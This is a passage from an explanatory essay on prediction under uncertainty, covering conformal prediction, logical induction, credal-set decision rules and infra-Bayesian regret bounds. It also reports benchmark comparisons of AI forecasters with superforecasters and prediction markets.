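Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a probability for each one. The set contains the true outcome with a probability that the user chooses.

Suppose the walker has a model that forecasts tomorrow's temperature and a record of its errors on 99 days that were not used to build it. She sorts the errors by size, and the 90th smallest is 3 degrees. If the 99 days and tomorrow are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, so tomorrow's temperature has at least a 90% chance of being within 3 degrees of the forecast.

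This method works with any forecaster and needs no prior. A bad forecaster only makes the ranges wider. The guarantee also applies to tomorrow's forecast, whereas the convergence theorem for universal induction bounds only the total error over all time.

But the 90% is an average over all kinds of days. If one day in five is stormy, ranges that are always right on calm days and right half the time on stormy ones still have 90% coverage. The set also doesn't give the probability of each temperature in it, so the walker can't use it to calculate an expected utility. She could choose the action with the best worst case within the set, but that ignores every outcome outside it. To guard against a disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance, she would need 99.99% coverage, and with fewer than 9,999 past cases the method can guarantee this only by including every possible outcome.

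Exchangeability fails when the climate or the seasons change. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a remedy that widens the prediction sets after a miss and narrows them slightly after a success, so that long-run coverage approaches the chosen level on every sequence. But coverage alone is a weak test, because a forecaster who allows any temperature on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth also has 90% coverage.

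### Logical induction

An ideal Bayesian gives every mathematical theorem probability 1, since it is true under every hypothesis. People with limited time can be unsure about mathematical statements, such as the claim that a particular distant digit of π is a 7. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a computable method for assigning probabilities to such statements.

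Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The price of the share is the statement's probability. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, and the prices are good if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Their algorithm constructs such prices. Each day it considers a few more traders from an endless list, limits what each can lose, and searches for prices at which their combined trades cannot gain much.

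Many properties follow, because a trader could exploit any market that lacked them. If a fast program lists theorems, the market learns to give them high probabilities as they are listed, even when the proofs take much longer to find. If no trader can find a pattern in the digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The calibration results are weaker than Dawid's, because over a suitable series of statements the average error keeps returning close to zero but may move away in between.

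Putnam's argument applies here because the method is computable. For example, each statement in a series can be true exactly when its own price on a certain day is below 50 cents. The prices approach 50 cents, and whether each statement is true depends on differences too small for the traders to exploit. The prices therefore never come to predict which statements are true, but they don't strongly favor the wrong answers either.

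These results hold only in the limit, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. It also has no standard decision rule. Market prices are an unreliable guide to what would happen after each possible action, because nobody ever settles a bet about an action the agent doesn't take. Those prices can be almost anything, which is the same problem the walker has with the bistro she never visits.

### Deciding without a single prior

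With all these methods, two reasonable priors can give the walker very different forecasts when she has little evidence. One response is to keep a credal set and use a decision rule that doesn't require a single probability. Maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, picks the action with the highest worst-case expected utility. Minimax regret, which Savage discussed in 1951, picks the action with the smallest largest-possible shortfall from the best alternative.

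The two rules can disagree even about an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain could be anything from 5% to 15%.

| | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 15% | Worst expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Sunglasses | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Maxmin expected utility recommends the umbrella, as the Choquet integral did for the same range of probabilities. Minimax regret recommends sunglasses, because carrying an umbrella at a 5% chance of rain loses more expected utility than going without one at a 15% chance. Critics of minimax regret object that adding a third option can reverse its choice between the first two, even if nobody would choose the third.

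Both rules, like the cautious rules for rare disasters, depend on which priors are in the set. If the walker's set contains every possible prior, observing more weather will never narrow her forecasts, because for any forecast for tomorrow, some prior in the set fits the past and predicts it. She has to leave some priors out, and neither rule offers a guarantee if the true one is among those she leaves out.

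### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesian theory, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, builds the credal set into each hypothesis, so a hypothesis can specify some features of the world and leave the rest open. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy argue that agents in the physical world need such hypotheses, because describing the world exactly takes far more computation than any agent inside it can perform. Their examples include a household robot that can predict how objects move but has only a vague idea of what people will do.

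In their framework, a model M gives each action a convex set of probability distributions over observations. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.) In each round nature may pick any distribution from the set, and its choice can depend on everything the agent has done. The value of an action under M is its worst-case expected reward, and the benchmark is the action with the highest such value. Over T rounds, regret is

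T × (best worst-case reward under M) − (expected total reward)

in the worst environment that is consistent with M.

For the walker, a model might consist only of the claim that the chance of rain never exceeds 10%. If her reward is 1 minus her loss, the worst-case expected reward is 0.90 for sunglasses and 0.88 for the umbrella, so the benchmark is 0.90 per day. Several models can be true at once. If a second model, that the chance never exceeds 2%, is also true, an agent with low regret against all its models will approach an average reward of at least 0.98 per day.

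Appel and Kosoy use a prediction market to learn which models to trust. Each model has a bettor that profits if the model is true and the market's forecasts are inconsistent with it. The market sets its odds so that the total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true model can't keep profiting forever, because it would eventually hold more than the total wealth, so the market's forecasts must become nearly consistent with that model.

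They also need a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the market overestimates rewards. Suppose a model correctly implies that a slot machine pays at least 0.7 on average, the machine actually averages 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the model, so the model's bettor has no reason to bet against it, but it could still lead the agent to choose the wrong machine.

The resulting bound is

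regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

β is an upper bound on the market's total inconsistency with a true model, α is an upper bound on its total overestimate of rewards, and δ is a small probability of failure. With 1,000 models and a δ of 1%, β is about 12, and over 10,000 rounds α is about 470, or 0.047 per round. The remaining term, the decision-estimation coefficient, measures how much reward the agent may have to give up while it can't yet tell some models apart. If the coefficient shrinks like some power of ε, and the estimation errors also grow slowly enough, the average regret goes to zero. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep the total regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1.

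Appel and Kosoy apply this to episodes in which an agent moves through a finite number of states. Their bound on regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the best earlier bound grows as the two-thirds power. For a million episodes, these powers are 1,000 and 10,000, before counting the other factors. However, the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states, and the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

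The theory still requires at least one true model in the class. A vague model is more likely to be true than a precise one, but it supports a weaker guarantee. The model "anything can happen" is always true, but it guarantees the walker only 0.7 per day, which is what she gets with the umbrella if it always rains. The bounds also assume that every round offers a new chance to do well, so they don't help with a mistake that ends the series.

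### Measured forecasting records

Practical forecasters have scores on questions whose answers later became known. Universal induction has no such record, because nobody can run it.

A language model's forecasting record doesn't show how well the universal mixture would do on the same questions. The mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any computable forecaster by at most the length of the forecaster's program, but a language model with 27 billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes about 216 billion bits to write down. Always answering 50% on 287 yes-or-no questions loses only 287 bits, so the bound is useless. The bound would be more informative if the mixture had also seen the model's training data, because the comparison would then be with the much shorter program that trains the model, but no one can carry out that test either.

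The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. A low score can be easy to get when few of the events happen. If only 5% do, saying 5% every time scores 0.0475. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model, on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with a forecast that ignores what the questions are about.

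The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model in its sample and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. The superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difference between old and new questions.

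Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the entrants see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether their forecasts improve on it. Among entrants with enough resolved questions, most (442) did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none did better once Dominus corrected for having run 527 tests.

The forecasting platform Metaculus had people and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Expert-advice methods are designed to keep weaker forecasters from lowering the team's score in this way, by shifting weight towards those with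 the best records.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, measured the accuracy and calibration of eight models on 287 questions, with subjects from central-bank decisions to film openings. The models had to forecast as of 1 July 2026 and could search only material published before then. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, had a Brier score of about 0.173. Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly as accurate, at 0.181, but its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 11 percentage points, against 6 for GPT-6 Astra. An error of 11 points could easily change the choice of someone whose decision depends on whether the chance of rain is above 1/8.

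On the 54 questions that Polymarket also covered, the leading models did about as well as the market. But on 76 of the 287 questions, the models on average did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, both with and without searching. Sometimes the whole public record was wrong, as when every published forecast overestimated a film's opening, and combining experts does not correct an error they all share.

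Forecasts by large crowds generally matched how often events happened in an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). Experts may still beat a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its own forecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket, with Alaska still undecided. The sample is small, and Good Judgment has an interest in the result. About two fifths of the difference comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance, against 43% on Polymarket.

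Most of these questions ask what will happen, but a decision-maker needs to know what will happen if she takes a particular action. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI forecasters at least as good as the best people on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Small errors in the probability of a rare disaster also barely affect a forecaster's expected Brier score. The error that led the walker to refuse a worthwhile precaution would add only about 0.00000002.

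### The methods side by side

The last column describes what happens when the truth lies outside a method's hypotheses or its other assumptions fail.

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Can it be computed? | Decision rule | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal induction | A program can compute the true probabilities or approximate them from below | Forecasts converge, and average extra loss goes to zero | No | Expected utility | Total log loss stays within a constant of any computable forecaster's |
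| Bayesian forecasting with a restricted class | The truth is in the chosen class | The same, within the class | Usually | Expected utility | May settle on a hypothesis that leads to bad decisions |
| Minimum description length (single hypothesis) | The truth is in the chosen class | Forecasts converge, but possibly after many more errors | Usually | Expected utility under the chosen hypothesis | Same weakness as restricted Bayesian forecasting |
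| Expert advice | Nothing about the data | Total loss close to the best expert's on every sequence | Yes, for a finite pool of computable experts | Follow experts according to their weights | Nothing to fail, but every expert may be poor |
| Conformal prediction | Exchangeable data | The set contains the outcome as often as promised | Yes | Best worst case within the set | Coverage can fail, though adaptive versions restore the long-run average |
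| Logical induction | Consistent axioms | No fast trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk | Yes, but far too slowly to use | None settled | With inconsistent axioms, the guarantees lapse |
| Maxmin expected utility | The truth is in the credal set | Expected utility at least as high as the calculated worst case | Often, for simple sets | Best worst case | No guarantee |
| Minimax regret | The truth is in the credal set | Expected regret no higher than the calculated maximum | Often, for simple sets | Smallest maximum regret | No guarantee |
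| Infra-Bayesian learning (Appel and Kosoy) | At least one partial model is true | In learnable classes, average reward approaches or exceeds that model's best worst case | For finite classes, but not efficiently | Best worst case, with exploration | No guarantee, though a vaguer model may still be true |
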